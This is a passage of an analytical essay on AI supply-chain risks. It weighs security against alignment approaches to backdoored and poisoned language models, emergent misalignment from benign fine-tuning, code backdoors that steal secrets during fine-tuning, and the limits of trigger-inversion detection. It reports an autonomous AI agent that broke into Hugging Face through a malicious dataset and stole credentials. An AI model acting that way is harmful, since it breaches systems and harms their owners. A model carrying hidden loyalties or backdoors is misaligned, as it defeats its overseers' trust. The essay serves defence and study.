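Security researchers tend to leave out failures that involve no attacker. In *Kerkoporta*, somebody always poisons the data. The advice to check a model's origin would not help an engineer who fine-tuned a coding agent on the bookshop's own records and found that it had become careless about deleting files, because every record would have come from a known and trustworthy source. Chu's survey mentions that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, but only in passing, in a discussion of supply-chain attacks.

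They also tend to overlook behaviour that spreads beyond the trigger. Syros and colleagues judge a backdoor by its attack success rate and its false-trigger rate, which is how often the model issues the attacker's command when the trigger is absent. Both rates count only that command. If the poisoned training also made the agent give malicious health advice, as training on insecure code did to GPT-4o, the false-trigger rate would still be zero, and a programming test would not reveal the problem either. This side effect would matter to the bookshop's customers even if the attacker did not care about it. It could also help defenders, since strange advice would give them a reason to inspect the model. There is no evidence that the poisoned agents behaved this way, but these rates could not have shown it.

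Incident response has the same weakness. It begins when somebody notices a problem, and it works well when the attacker has left evidence. People may never notice that a model has become slightly worse at judging risk.

### Files, prices and ordinary precautions

Alignment researchers more often overlook the fact that a dataset is a file that software has to open. They usually treat it as text that a model will learn from. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. According to Elastic, a security company, the agent used a malicious dataset to make a processing program reveal files and then run code. It then stole credentials and moved into other parts of the network. The attack did not involve training a model, so an audit of every model on the site would not have detected it.

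Some models come with their own program code, which users have to run to load them. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) considers a publisher who hides instructions in that code. A company downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private data, and the hidden instructions run during training. When the company puts the model online, the publisher can extract secrets from the private data by asking the model questions. The weights may be sound when the company downloads them, so it would need someone to read the code as well as test the model.

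After the break-in, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Elastic's researchers matched the stages of the attack to detection rules, some already in use because the individual steps were familiar. Alignment research offers little comparable guidance on how to respond when an audit finds a secret loyalty in a model. The company would need to know which other models were trained on the same data, whether that model had written any code, and who could have planted the loyalty.

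Forethought's note is better than most alignment work in this respect, because it treats access to files as decisive and recommends finding the cheapest additional security measures. But it doesn't estimate the cost of the attacks it describes, and it recommends tamper-proof records without explaining how to build them. Cost estimates would help a company decide what to do first. If bribing one engineer to swap a model is cheaper than spending months on undetectable poisoned data, the company should restrict who can replace models before it pays for a better audit.

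Security engineers can already make such a bribe less useful by requiring two people to approve each change, keeping logs where those people cannot edit them, and giving each employee only the access the job requires. These measures would not reveal a loyalty that arose without anybody planting it, but they would help against most of the attackers on Forethought's list.

### Does planning for the worst attacker cover accidents?

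Security researchers accused of neglecting accidents could reply that an attacker can deliberately cause anything that might happen by chance. On this view, a system that withstands the worst attacker should also withstand accidents.

The argument is valid under certain conditions. Let A be the set of training files that the defender has considered, T(a) the model that results from training on file a, and H the harm that this model does. If an accidental file x belongs to A, then

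H(T(x)) ≤ max over a in A of H(T(a)).

If a provider has kept the right-hand side low, the inequality therefore also protects it against x, but only when x is in A.

Suppose the bookshop's provider plans for a customer who may upload any 20,000 conversations, including harmless ones chosen to do the most damage to safeguards. A defence that works against every such upload will also cover the bookshop's own file. If the provider plans only for customers who upload openly harmful conversations, a filter could stop all of them and still let the bookshop damage its own model's safeguards with an innocent file.

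H also has to measure the harm in question. If the provider measures only how often the model answers dangerous requests, a low maximum does not show whether emergent misalignment has occurred.

Testers also rarely know the true maximum. They know the worst result among the attacks they tried, but the true maximum may be higher. An accident may be worse than anything the testers thought of.

Searches for planted triggers show how narrow the set can be. In outline, trigger inversion on a language model looks for a short string t that makes a chosen output y likely across many prompts x:

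max over t of the average of log p(y | x + t).

This search suits the backdoors in TrojAI's main language-model round, where each trigger and each response was a fixed sequence of tokens. But it could miss the behaviour of the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on recipes. That model gave bad answers when the subject of fishing came up, which can happen in countless ways, and the answers varied, so no single t and y describe the behaviour.

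A search for planted triggers can still miss some kinds. Reese and colleagues describe a competition in which teams tried to reconstruct the triggers hidden in an image classifier, and 100 people then tried to identify each reconstruction from eight options. One TrojAI team had designed its method mainly for small patches added to a picture. From its reconstructions, 92% of people identified a clownfish patch, but only 5% identified a trigger that gave the whole picture the texture of elephant skin, fewer than guessing would produce.

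Some searches for sabotage also find accidental flaws. TrojAI's detectors repeatedly flagged clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts from ordinary data. Because IARPA wanted to find sabotage, the testers counted these as false positives, and the researchers developed ways to tell them apart from planted backdoors. Many of these detections would have been useful to someone worried about accidents. Reese and colleagues recognise this, writing that some of the methods can help find and fix safety flaws.

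A defence against attackers can make accidents more likely. TAR, for example, left a model complying with more harmful requests than before. Its designers concentrated on what an attacker could do to the model after release, but ordinary users would have experienced the side effects.

Whether a remedy covers accidents therefore depends partly on how it works. Signatures and access controls keep attackers away from the data and the weights, but they don't prevent honest mistakes by people with permission to change them. Restricting an agent's actions works whatever the cause of its behaviour. If the bookshop's coding agent cannot delete the customer database, the database is safe from it whether a saboteur, carelessly chosen training data or a goal of its own led the agent to try. The chatbot is harder to restrict because its job is to talk to customers, and it can name the murderer without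 any special permissions.
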